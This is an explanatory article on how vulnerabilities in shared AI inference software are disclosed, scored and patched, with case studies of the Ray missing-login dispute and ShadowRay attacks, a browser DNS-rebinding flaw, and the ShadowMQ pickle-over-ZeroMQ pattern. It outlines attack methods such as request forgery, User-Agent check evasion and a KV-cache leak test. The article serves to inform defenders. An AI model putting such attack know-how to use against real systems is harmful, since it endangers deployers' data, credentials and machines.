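# How security flaws in shared AI inference software are disclosed, and who must act on the warnings

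## What an inference runtime is, and how a flaw in one becomes public

An inference runtime is the software that loads a trained AI model and answers requests with it. A company that rents a model from a provider doesn't have to choose a runtime, because the provider runs it. A company that hosts a model itself, for privacy or cost, usually picks one of a few free, open-source programs: vLLM or SGLang on large servers, or Ollama on anything from a laptop to a cloud machine. A runtime that listens on a network is also called an inference server. Other shared programs run alongside it, such as Ray, which spreads work over many machines, and LiteLLM, which routes requests between models.

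Many organisations run the same few inference programs, so a flaw in one program affects many of them at once. The disclosure system affects who hears about the flaw, how soon, and whether anyone must act on it. That system developed around ordinary software, and the volume of reports in 2026 has badly strained it.

### The layers under a request

When an employee types a question into a company's internal chatbot, the question goes first to the AI gateway, a program between applications and model providers that chooses a model for each request and holds the access keys. The gateway forwards the question to the machine that hosts the model, where a web framework (for vLLM, the Python package Starlette) accepts the connection and passes the text to the runtime. The runtime splits the text into tokens, groups it with other people's requests and places the data in the memory of the graphics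 chip, or GPU. A numerical library, often PyTorch, supplies the mathematical operations, and the GPU driver sends them to the chip.

*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this stack into two halves. Software on the ordinary processor directs the work, while the GPU does the arithmetic and holds most of the private data, including the KV cache, which is the model's stored working on each conversation so far. The directing half is large and changes quickly. By the paper's count, vLLM has 146,000 lines of code, took in 7,500 recorded changes in a year and loads 244 libraries, and PyTorch alone has 2.4 million lines. Each library is a dependency, meaning software that another program includes and relies on, and a flaw in one can become a flaw in the runtime. The Nixpkgs security tracker, which serves the NixOS version of Linux, lists one such flaw in Starlette, rated 9.1 out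 of 10 for severity. Starlette trusted the web servers in front of it too readily, so callers could use vLLM without the access key that the operator had set. Version 0.22.0 of vLLM fixed the problem.

The same components recur mostly because they are easy to get. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, note that a single command installs Ollama, that Google Cloud publishes instructions for it, and that Amazon's and DigitalOcean's clouds offer it with one click. Deployers, meaning organisations that run the software in their own systems, also get its default settings. Ollama ships without built-in authentication, and its official Docker image (a ready-packaged copy) accepts connections from every network the machine is on if the deployer follows the standard recipe. A deployer can therefore unintentionally put an open server on the internet.

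### What an intruder gains

The worst class of flaw is remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. If that machine serves a model, the attacker can copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. This is no loss if anyone can download the model, but it is if a company has tuned the model on its own records. The attacker can also read users' prompts and the model's replies, which pass through the machine in readable form. If the gateway runs there too, its provider keys let the attacker use paid models at the victim's expense. A cloud machine also often carries credentials for the wider cloud account, which may give access to storage and databases unrelated to AI.

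Shi and colleagues tested a quieter attack. They used a published vLLM flaw to replace one function so that every request drew on the first user's cached conversation. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, sent greetings at the same moment, the server greeted both as Alice. This was a small laboratory test by a team proposing a defence, but the leak took place inside the GPU, which conventional security tools do not monitor.

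Most of the flaws are of familiar kinds. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) covers 295 GitHub advisories on packages for language models. Code injection was the most common type, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialization had 22 each. Unsafe deserialization means rebuilding a data object from untrusted input in a way that can run code hidden in it. The study found no type of coding weakness unique to language models.

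Counts of the flaws in each component vary by source. Flaws are usually counted in CVEs, public identifiers that are each assigned to one known vulnerability. Shi and colleagues published their counts in 2026 but did not give the date they made them. Radical Notion's *vllm-project vllm Vulnerabilities*, an undated page on an aggregator site, gives a higher figure for vLLM than theirs.

| Component | What it does | CVEs | Counted by |
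|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | runtime | 31 | Shi and colleagues, 2026 |
| vLLM | runtime | 37 | Radical Notion, undated, records since 2024 |
| Triton Server | runtime | 7 | Shi and colleagues, 2026 |
| PyTorch | numerical library | 18 | Shi and colleagues, 2026 |
| TensorFlow | numerical library | 439 | Shi and colleagues, 2026 |
| Transformers | model library | 4 | Shi and colleagues, 2026 |
| ONNX | model exchange format | 4 | Shi and colleagues, 2026 |

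These numbers probably reflect how closely each program has been examined as much as how dangerous it is. It is hard to believe that Transformers, with 615,000 lines of code, has had only four flaws serious enough to be numbered while TensorFlow has had more than a hundred times as many. Shi and colleagues also did not count Ollama, SGLang, Ray or LiteLLM, so the table does not rank the programs that matter most here.

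### One flaw, from report to patch

Suppose an invented runtime called Ferry lets users attach a picture by giving its web address, and the Ferry server fetches the picture without checking where the address leads. A user could give the address of a machine inside the company's network that cannot be reached from outside, and Ferry would fetch whatever is there. This flaw is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). On a cloud machine, Ferry may even fetch the machine's own credentials.

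A researcher who notices this would normally tell Ferry's maintainers, the people who look after the project, in private and publish only after a fix or an agreed deadline, a practice called coordinated disclosure. GitHub, which hosts the code of most such projects, has a private reporting form that more than 1.7 million projects have switched on, according to its *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). Private reports across the site rose from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, so a good report about Ferry may go unread among poor ones.

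The next step is triage, in which someone decides whether the report is correct and how much it matters. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* assigns this to a dedicated team. The team also works on the fix with the reporter and the maintainers, drafts an advisory (a published notice describing the vulnerability, the affected versions and the remedy), and arranges for the fix and advisory to be released together. Ferry may have only one volunteer with a day job, who may never answer, or may reply that fetching internal pages is not a flaw because deployers should have isolated the server. The researcher can then turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between the people who find vulnerabilities and the people who make the software, and publishes its own vulnerability notes.

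While the maintainers work on a fix, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret, an arrangement called an embargo. Some projects tell a few outsiders early. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced advance notice of vLLM flaws, but at that point only for distributors of open-source operating systems. A bank that ran vLLM directly would have learned of a flaw on publication day, at the same time as attackers.

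An embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the same flaw, and AI tools have made that hard to rely on. The Linux kernel's security team now sees several researchers find the same bug with AI, often on the same day. Its revised guide therefore has such bugs fixed in public and keeps only the exploit details private, according to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026). The maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, have asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity publicly, and Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, urged other projects to do the same. Anthropic, which reports flaws that its models find, is shortening its deadlines instead. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will publish serious flaws after 30 days rather than 90, which would give the volunteer a month if Anthropic had found the Ferry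 flaw. It will also aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply rather than 30, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

GitHub gives maintainers a draft advisory and a temporary private copy of the code in which to write the patch (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*). The patch may be too narrow. Ferry's volunteer, for example, might add an address check to the code that loads pictures but forget the code that loads sound. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists a similar case in vLLM, where the patches for three earlier advisories missed a request forgery flaw in the image and audio code for one family of models. Releasing the patch before the advisory is also risky, because anyone can read the public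 code and work back to the flaw. A project that adds the patch on Monday and publishes the advisory on Friday gives attackers a four-day head start.

The maintainers also ask for a CVE number, which GitHub can assign. Scanners, mailing lists and government catalogues use it to refer to the flaw, and a flaw without one is easy to overlook. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the count for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November. The dates in the records deserve some caution, because MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE programme, has admitted to wrong publication times in 87% of its own recent records. *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) reported this for Socket, a company that sells security tools.

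Ferry's advisory now appears on the project's own GitHub page as a repository advisory, which few people beyond the project's followers will see. To reach everyone else, it needs a reviewed entry in GitHub's global Advisory Database. Dependabot, the service that warns projects about flaws in their dependencies, sends no alerts for entries that GitHub copies unreviewed from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to GitHub's *Global security advisories*. Reviewers check, among other things, that the advisory gives the package's name exactly as users install it. If the package is listed as "ferry" but users install "ferry-server", the alert may never go out.

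Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents on the Patch Path* that the median wait between a project's own advisory and GitHub's reviewed one rose from 0.4 days in January 2026 to 5.7 days in May and 41.4 days in September. The data cover only advisories that GitHub had finished reviewing by 23 September, so the medians exclude those still in the queue. GitHub blames the delays on the volume of advisories. It published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May, more than five times its usual monthly output, and still fell behind.

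The National Vulnerability Database also has a backlog. NIST, the US standards agency that runs it, used to try to add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE. Since 15 April 2026, it has done this only for CVEs that meet its priority criteria, and the rest get a bare listing unless someone asks for more (NIST, 2026). If a flaw in Ferry gets only a bare listing, a scanner that relies on NIST's product lists will not flag anyone's copy.

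Scanners also need a record of what a deployer has installed, which is hard to get when Ferry came inside a chatbot that the deployer bought from someone else. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of every component in a product and its version, is meant to solve this. A deployer who has one can search it on the day an advisory comes out. Its accuracy depends on the tool that made it. A tool that reads the package manager's records, for example, can miss a library that someone compiled into another package. The need for such lists is growing. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that the number of affected packages kept rising even as projects fixed individual flaws.

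The last step is for the deployer to install the fix, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Xu and colleagues scanned the internet for open Ollama servers daily for the year to February 2026 and tracked five CVEs. Between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running a version older than the fix were ever upgraded in place. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since an operator who moved to a new machine with a new address would not be counted as upgrading. But most of the improvement they saw came from old servers disappearing and new ones arriving with newer versions.

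### Severity, and who has to act

The score that accompanies most advisories comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose damage stays within the vulnerable component, the basic score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal:

- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability
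- exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI, where the factors stand for the attacker's access route, the difficulty of the attack, the privileges it needs and whether a user has to help

The Nixpkgs security tracker shows how CVE-2026-44222, a flaw in vLLM, got its severity score of 6.5, or "medium". An attacker can exploit it over the network (0.85), with little difficulty (0.77), from an ordinary account (0.62) and without any action by another user (0.85), which gives an exploitability score of 2.84. The flaw harms only availability, but severely (0.56), which gives an impact score of 3.60. The sum of the two scores is rounded up to 6.5. If the attack had needed no account, the total would have been 7.5.

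The CVSS score doesn't reflect how many organisations run vLLM or whether anyone is attacking it, so GitHub recommends reading it alongside a second score, EPSS, which estimates the chance of an attack in the next 30 days. Of the advisories from 2025, 392 were critical by CVSS and 11 by EPSS, according to @IT's Japanese-language article *もう「CVSSで重大→修正急務」は限界* (2026).

Nobody in Ferry's story has had to act so far, because a project's advisory, a Dependabot alert and a CERT/CC note are all non-binding. A deployer who ignores them breaks no rule by that alone. A binding order is legally enforceable against a named group and usually sets a deadline. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. US federal civilian agencies must deal with the listed flaws by set deadlines, but for everyone else the list is advice. None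 of the 37 vLLM records that Radical Notion counted was on it. EU law places reporting duties on those who make software. A private company in Ohio that only runs Ferry is subject to neither the CISA deadlines nor the EU reporting duties.

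## Ray: the developer disputed the flaw and attackers used it

In 2023, researchers told Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, that anyone who could reach a Ray cluster over a network could run commands on it. Anyscale replied, roughly, that nothing was wrong because deployers should have isolated the cluster. By early 2024, attackers were breaking into clusters through this flaw. In October 2026, the public record of the flaw still carried the label "disputed".

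### Why Ray sits under so many AI services

Ray is an open-source program that spreads Python work across a cluster of machines. A user submits a job, which can be a script or any other command, and Ray finds free processors and GPUs and runs it there. AI teams adopted Ray because the largest models do not fit in one machine's memory, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*. Oligo sells software that detects attacks on running programs, and it is the source of most of what is known about attacks on Ray.

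Ray Serve, Ray's component for serving models, starts copies of a model, adds more as traffic grows and distributes requests among them. A separate inference runtime runs the model. The version described in Ray's *Release Highlights* works with vLLM's standard server and can route requests based on what each copy already has in its cache. A company that serves a large model on vLLM may therefore also be running Ray, with control over every machine involved.

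Ray's dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster, shares its network address with the Jobs API, which other programs use to submit jobs. Until November 2025 neither had a login of its own, so anyone with access to the network could run anything on the cluster, and often do more than that. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, Ray's machines get full permissions over the account's virtual machines and file storage by default (Bishop Fox, 2023).

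### The 2023 report and Anyscale's answer

On 28 August 2023, the security testing firm Bishop Fox told Anyscale about three flaws: a request forgery flaw of the Ferry kind, a flaw that let outsiders read files on the server, and the missing login, which became CVE-2023-48022. Protect AI, a security company that ran a site for reporting bugs, had already received a report of the request forgery flaw in July 2022 but did not publish it until November 2023. Bishop Fox learned of the overlap only near the end of its own 90-day deadline. An independent researcher, Bryce Bearchell, had also reported the missing login through Protect AI's site, where the reports were closed because Anyscale considered the behaviour intentional.

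Anyscale explained its reasoning in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), published on 30 November, two days after the CVE record appeared. By then it had fixed four of the five flaws that researchers had published that month, though it called them bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Anyscale argued that Ray is designed to run other people's code, so anyone who can reach the dashboard is already allowed to run any command, and a bug that lets them do so gives them nothing new. In its view, the security boundary lies outside the cluster, and deployers have to keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster.

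The fifth report concerned the missing login, which was part of Ray's design. Anyscale said it had considered adding a login but held back because users might trust it too much and neglect to secure the network around the cluster. It also conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a later release as an extra layer of protection, which it did two years later.

### What the "disputed" label did

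A supplier that disagrees with a CVE record can challenge it under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*. The challenge goes first to the numbering authority that issued the record, and can then go to the bodies above it, up to a council. If the challenge has merit but the authority will not change the record, a last-resort authority tags the record DISPUTED, which means the programme takes no side. MITRE, which issued the number for Ray's missing login, attributes such disputes partly to suppliers that lack a security process and partly to poor communication.

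The "disputed" tag on the Ray record was meant to be neutral, but in practice it favoured Anyscale. Oligo reported that many scanners skip disputed records, and that the flaw was absent from OSV, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, despite a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Security teams that relied on those tools had no warning. Oligo has a commercial reason to stress this gap, since its product competes with scanners that inspect code before it runs, but GitHub's records support its account. GitHub's global database took in the flaw in November 2023 and did not review it until 30 September 2025, according to OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2*. Projects that depended on Ray presumably got no Dependabot alert about the flaw during those 22 months.

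OSV now lists the flaw. Its record, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), last changed on 24 October 2026, still marks the flaw as disputed and gives Anyscale's position that Ray is not meant for use outside "a strictly controlled network environment".

### ShadowRay

Oligo published its findings in March 2024 and named the campaign ShadowRay. Attackers had submitted jobs to Ray clusters that were open to the internet. Most of the clusters Oligo identified already had cryptocurrency miners or connections that let an attacker type commands remotely. Oligo also found database passwords, keys to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights. Some kept a history of past commands, which would have shown an intruder where to look next.

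The scale of the attacks is less certain. Oligo reported "thousands" of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines. Censys, which sells data from internet scans, found 315 hosts with exposed Ray dashboards on 28 March 2024 (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). The figures are consistent if Oligo counted individual machines and Censys saw one dashboard per cluster, but Oligo did not explain its count. Its estimate that the machines were worth almost a billion dollars is less reliable. Reaching that total would take more than 1,100 machines even at the highest Amazon rental price Oligo quotes, $858,480 a year. Rental value is also a poor guide to what the attackers earned.

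The evidence for the start date is also thin. The first mining program that Oligo noticed was installed on 21 February 2024. Oligo found that the address involved had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023, and inferred that the attacks might have begun before the flaw was public. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack campaigns, gives September 2023 as the first sighting, but it relies on Oligo's report, so it isn't independent evidence.

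Oligo found a second campaign in early November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes new attackers exploiting the same flaw, possibly since September 2024. They used Ray's own scheduling to run mining software on every machine in a cluster, limited processor use to about 60% to avoid attention, and shut down rival miners. Leftover comments suggest that a language model wrote some of their code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November after Oligo reported it. They had moved to GitHub by 10 November, and when their repository there was taken down on 17 November, they opened another the same day.

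Lumelsky and Elbaz reported more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, a count from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. Some of these were honeypots, which are decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attacks. The figure does not count compromised servers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz gave no number for those. The size of the increase is also uncertain. They compared the figure with "a few thousand" in 2024, but the caption to their chart calls the increase tenfold, which would imply a starting point above 20,000. A large rise still seems likely.

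By this time the main databases listed the flaw and scanners could find it, but there was still no patched version to install. Deployers still had to rely on configuration, keeping the cluster off the open network and checking that it was really off.

### The second flaw: a browser inside the boundary

Developers often run Ray on a laptop to try out a script. Even when the Jobs API accepts connections only from that laptop, which seems to meet Anyscale's condition because no stranger can connect, scripts from any website the developer visits run in a browser on the same machine and can try to reach the API. Ray's makers had anticipated this. Browsers attach a label called the User-Agent to each request, normally beginning with "Mozilla", and Ray refused requests whose label began that way.

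Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains for Anyscale why the check failed. The web standard allows a page's script to change the label. Firefox and Safari follow the standard here but Chrome does not, so the attack did not work in Chrome. Browsers also restrict how a page from one site can use another site. The researchers got round this rule with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat the developer's own machine as part of the attacker's site. Visiting a malicious page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement, could then be enough to let an attacker run commands on the laptop.

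Coordinated disclosure worked as it should. A researcher at Oligo had the idea for evading the label check, and Jonathan Leitschuh, then at Socket, worked out the rest and reported it privately, according to the credits reproduced in Strobes' *CVE-2025-62593*. On 26 November 2025, Anyscale released the fix, Ray 2.52.0, and the project published its advisory. In unusually blunt text, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), the project blamed the Ray team's "longstanding decision" not to put authentication on critical interfaces.

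Estimates of the danger differed. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) gives a severity of 9.4. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates the flaw Important rather than Critical because an attack needs both DNS rebinding and a victim who opens a page. In its first assessment, dated 28 November and preserved in MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), CISA said that a demonstration of the attack existed, that attackers could not automate it, and that a successful attack would give them total control.

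Nearly nine months later, on 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue. A CISA directive gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to patch Ray or stop running it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Saglam called the listing accurate and urged everyone on an older version to upgrade.

Three days is not long to find Ray, let alone patch it. AI teams usually install it as a Python package, so it may never appear in a company's list of software, according to *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) by Field Effect, a firm that sells security monitoring. Field Effect and Saglam both told operators to check developers' machines and container images as well as their main servers. Starting a machine from an old image brings the flaw back.

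### What the listing proves

CISA did not publish its evidence. The best public account of an attempted attack is Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet*, from Bitsight, a company that sells assessments of cyber risk. It covers a network of hijacked devices whose operators tried 174 different exploits against Bitsight's honeypots between May 2025 and February 2026. The operators first used the new Ray flaw on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE record appeared. Godinho attributes the early use to a demonstration that was already circulating.

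The attack almost certainly failed, because the botnet's request carried a User-Agent beginning with "Mozilla", and older versions of Ray refused such requests. Godinho concludes that the User-Agent made the exploit ineffective, and notes that the same operators botched other exploits. Field Effect later cited the botnet as a sign that attackers had moved quickly to weaponise the flaw, but did not mention this problem.

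The 2025 flaw matters only for requests that come through a browser, but RondoDox scans the internet and sends its requests straight to servers. If its operators had left out the label, their request would have succeeded against an exposed Ray server, but only because of the 2023 flaw, which let anyone submit work to the Jobs API. An observer who sees a hostile job arrive at a honeypot could easily attribute it to the wrong flaw.

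So the listing is good evidence that CISA believed attackers were using the flaw. Outsiders can't tell from it how many organisations were hit or whether CISA's evidence included a successful break-in, and it isn't known whether RondoDox was part of that evidence. These gaps hardly matter to an operator, because upgrading is much less trouble than dealing with a compromised cluster, but they matter more to anyone who uses the catalogue to measure attacks on AI systems. An operator who waited for the listing before patching would have left the flaw open for almost nine months after the first known attempt.

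An operator could comply with the order and still be exposed. Ray 2.52.0 closed the route through the browser and added a login that requires each request to carry a secret token, but users had to switch the login on. A cluster open to the internet that moved to 2.52.0 without doing so would still accept jobs from strangers.

### Is an insecure default a vulnerability?

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and can issue CVE numbers, gave that last problem its own number, CVE-2025-34351, on 26 November 2025, the day of the fix. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* scores it at 9.3 and credits Leitschuh. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) shows that VulnCheck withdrew the number on 2 December at MITRE's request, because it conflicted with the existing record from 2023 and "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on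 the vendor's product security model".

The first reason is routine. The second goes much further, because it lets the supplier's own account of how its product should be used decide whether the product is vulnerable. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 record, which covers the same behaviour, has a severity score of 9.8, and remains in place, marked by MITRE as disputed.

The programme's rules have not settled the matter. Rule 4.1.4 has held that insecure default settings "SHOULD" count as vulnerabilities, but the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* define "SHOULD" as recommended, which leaves room to refuse. Critics of the rule object that "insecure" means different things to different people and that numbering authorities cannot apply the rule consistently. They also worry that suppliers will make worse design choices just to avoid a CVE. The rule does have precedent in a long list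 of past CVEs for insecure defaults.

Anyscale's case is better than it may sound. Ray is meant to run submitted code, so it will always look dangerous to someone who assumes strangers can reach it. When a vulnerability record names no fixed version, scanners keep flagging the software after every upgrade. Anyscale's worry about a false sense of security is also reasonable. The Ray team warns in its documentation that tokens are sent unencrypted over ordinary web connections and never expire, and that nobody should put a cluster directly on the internet without encryption.

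But people who have not read the documentation get the default settings, and attackers found many such people. Oligo says that the industry experts it spoke to had not heard of the dashboard's Jobs API, and that Ray's own guide to installing it on Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters, encouraged users to expose the dashboard. If so, Anyscale was warning deployers about a mistake that its own instructions made likely.

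The browser flaw is probably the strongest evidence against treating the login as optional, because it worked against developers who had followed the guidance and whose laptops accepted no outside connections. The attack came through the browser, which was already running on the laptop and routinely runs code from the websites people visit. Ray's developers fixed the flaw as a vulnerability, and Saglam acknowledges that a token would have stopped it.

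Anyscale now largely accepts that Ray needs a login. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called it "a missing layer" and promised to make it the default later. The post described the first version as opt-out, but according to VulnCheck and a later post by Saglam, users had to opt in. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication for clusters that a script starts on the local machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. In 2.59, a cluster started from the command line with no token available still runs without one and only logs a warning.

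The supplier knows the product best but has a reputation to protect, and finders such as Oligo and VulnCheck have products to sell, so neither is a neutral judge of whether an unwise default should get a number. Numbering every such default would also add to a system that is already failing to keep up. The Ray case suggests assigning a number only when many deployers will foreseeably run the software in the unsafe way. A numbering authority can judge that from internet scans without deciding who is to blame. Vulnerability scanners could also show disputed records with the supplier's objection attached instead of dropping them.

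Companies that package Ray can also restrict access to it for their customers. Red Hat, for instance, automatically applies network isolation and mutual authentication to every Ray cluster created in its OpenShift AI product. Its customers get the controlled network that Anyscale assumes, even if they have not read about CVE-2023-48022.

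## ShadowMQ: one insecure design copied into several runtimes

In November 2025, Oligo Security described a flaw in six AI programs from different makers. All six unpacked network messages in a way that let the sender run code on the receiving machine. No single developer could fix all six, whereas Ray had one developer, who could eventually add the missing login. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* names the pattern and attributes its spread to developers copying code between projects. The evidence for copying is good for three of the six.

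### A message queue that runs what it receives

A runtime that serves a very large model divides the work among several processes, sometimes on several machines, that constantly exchange data. Many runtimes do this with ZeroMQ, a free messaging library. One process opens a socket, a point on the network that other programs can connect to, and messages queue there until a process reads them. In the programs Oligo examined, the sockets accepted messages without checking who sent them.

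To send a Python object, a program turns it into bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the object from them. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. A pickled message contains both data and instructions for rebuilding the object. Python carries out those instructions as it reads them, so whoever writes the message can choose what the receiver does. This flaw is called unsafe deserialization. JSON, a common text format, avoids it by carrying only plain data.

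The Python version of ZeroMQ, pyzmq, has a function, recv_pyobj, that receives and unpickles a message. It is two lines long and, according to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*, about eight years old. A developer who calls it on an open socket lets strangers run code on the machine, though the developer's own code may never mention pickle. The maintainer of pyzmq agreed with Oligo that the function was safe only with trusted senders, but said that Meta, not pyzmq, had chosen to use it on an open socket. The pyzmq project has since added a warning and rewritten its examples so that programs sign their messages.

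The danger depended on how each program arranged its sockets. In Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on Meta's models, anyone who could reach the socket could attack the inference server directly. vLLM's receiving sockets were on a cluster's secondary machines and connected out to the primary one, so an attacker had to take over the primary machine or redirect the traffic between them, as the CVE Program's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025) explains. The flaw in vLLM mainly helped an intruder who was already inside to reach the rest of the cluster.

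### How the design travelled

Oligo noticed the pattern in Llama Stack in 2024 and then searched for it in other inference programs. The clearest evidence of copying is in SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM" and contains vLLM's method of unpacking messages. Modular's inference server, Max, borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang, according to Oligo.

Oligo's report doesn't connect Llama Stack or NVIDIA's runtime, TensorRT-LLM, to the others in this way. The Hacker News (2025) called Meta's flaw the root cause of the series, but Oligo doesn't show that any other project copied code from Llama Stack. Meta's flaw was only the first that Oligo found. Meta and NVIDIA may have independently combined ZeroMQ and pickle because that combination is the easiest to use.

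Oligo attributes the copying to AI projects competing on speed and borrowing whatever makes a rival fast. It adds that coding assistants such as ChatGPT repeat common examples, even unsafe ones, which is plausible, though Oligo offers no evidence for it here. Code can become riskier when it is copied. vLLM's maintainers could point out that few people used the affected setup and that the old engine containing it was off by default, but neither fact protects users of another program that copied the code.

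### What each maker did

The table combines Oligo's account with the makers' notices and the public vulnerability records. Oligo gave the date of its private report only for Meta.

| Project | CVE | Reported | Fixed | Was the fix complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | 29 September 2024 | 10 October 2024, version 0.0.41 | Yes: JSON replaced pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | No date published | No patch; advisory on 6 May 2025 | No: maintainers left the old engine as it was; GitHub lists 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version |
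| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | No date published | Bulletin on 29 April 2025, version 0.18.2 | Apparently, for this flaw; similar ones followed in 2026 |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | No date published | June 2025 according to Oligo; first fixed release 25.6.0 | Apparently |
| SGLang | None for the flaw Oligo reported | No date published | Partial fixes, undated | No: the same design in other components later received CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 |
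| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No date published | None by November 2025 | No |

Oligo lists vLLM's flaw as fixed because a new engine had replaced the vulnerable one as the default. The maintainers wrote that they had "decided not to fix this issue", because the old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and fixing it would have required invasive changes. The two accounts are compatible, since most users were safe but anyone who still ran the old engine across several machines had to rely on a secure network.

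The records differ on which versions of vLLM have the flaw. The CVE record lists versions only up to 0.8.5.post1, while GitHub's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), last changed in December 2025, covers everything before 0.10.0. A company running version 0.9.2 could therefore get a warning from a scanner that uses GitHub's data but not from one that uses the CVE record.

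NVIDIA's fix made the receiver check each message for a cryptographic code that only a sender with the right key can produce. Meta and Modular went further and replaced pickle with formats that carry no instructions. NVIDIA has since published more flaws of the same type in other parts of TensorRT-LLM. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one in a server component. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24233* (2026) describes another in the restricted version of pickle that TensorRT-LLM uses to load model weights. These flaws suggest that fixing one socket leaves a lot of similar code to check, though they don't show that the 2025 repair failed.

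Modular's flaw was probably wider than its CVE description, which limits the problem to an experimental option. In its analysis *CVE-2025-60455*, the application security vendor Miggo examined the patches and found that Modular's general class for receiving ZeroMQ messages used pickle by default.

### Formal bulletins and open-source advisories

Meta fixed the flaw 11 days after Oligo's report and published a CVE record 13 days after that. Meta's two-sentence description in the CVE Program's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024) gives the cause (pickle on a socket) and the remedy (JSON), but identifies the fixed version by the 40-character code of a change to the source, so a deployer who had installed release 0.0.40 couldn't tell from it whether that release was safe. Oligo's blog post gave the release number. Meta did better with a later Llama Stack flaw, for which OSV's *CVE-2025-55178* (2025) gives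 a release number and a link to the code change.

Meta's flaw received severity scores ranging from 6.3 to 9.8. Oligo attributes the 6.3 to Meta, but the record shows that CISA added it. Snyk, which sells vulnerability scanning, gave the 9.8. CISA rated the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, yet described the technical impact as "total" in the same entry. If it had rated all three as high, the formula given earlier would have produced 8.8. An organisation that promptly patches only "high" and "critical" flaws would have delayed fixing this one if it relied on CISA's score.

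NVIDIA's bulletins follow a fixed form. The *Security Bulletin* (2026) for TensorRT-LLM, for example, first gives the version to install, then lists the flaws in a table. For the 2025 flaw, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) gives NVIDIA's severity score of 8.8, the fixed version and the general category of flaw, unsafe deserialization. It doesn't mention ZeroMQ or pickle, or credit a finder. Oligo reports that the National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw 9.3, but the copy of the database's entry in this record shows only NVIDIA's score.

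Operators of TensorRT-LLM could act on NVIDIA's notice even though it omitted the cause of the flaw. Maintainers of other runtimes needed that detail more, because nothing in the notice would have prompted them to check their own message queues. Omitting it probably did little to slow attackers, who could compare the old and new code on GitHub. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting tensorrt-llm package* (2025) named the responsible ZeroMQ class four weeks after the CVE record appeared.

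The UAE Cyber Security Council passed on NVIDIA's bulletin as a recommendation the next day in its *Security Updates* (2025). But it swapped two digits of the CVE number, so anyone who searched for the number it gave would not have found this flaw.

vLLM's volunteers and company engineers published the fullest explanation of all. Their advisory sets out which deployments are at risk, links to the exact lines of code, describes how an attacker could get in, and gives the reasons for leaving the old engine alone. Its weakness is the absence of a patch.

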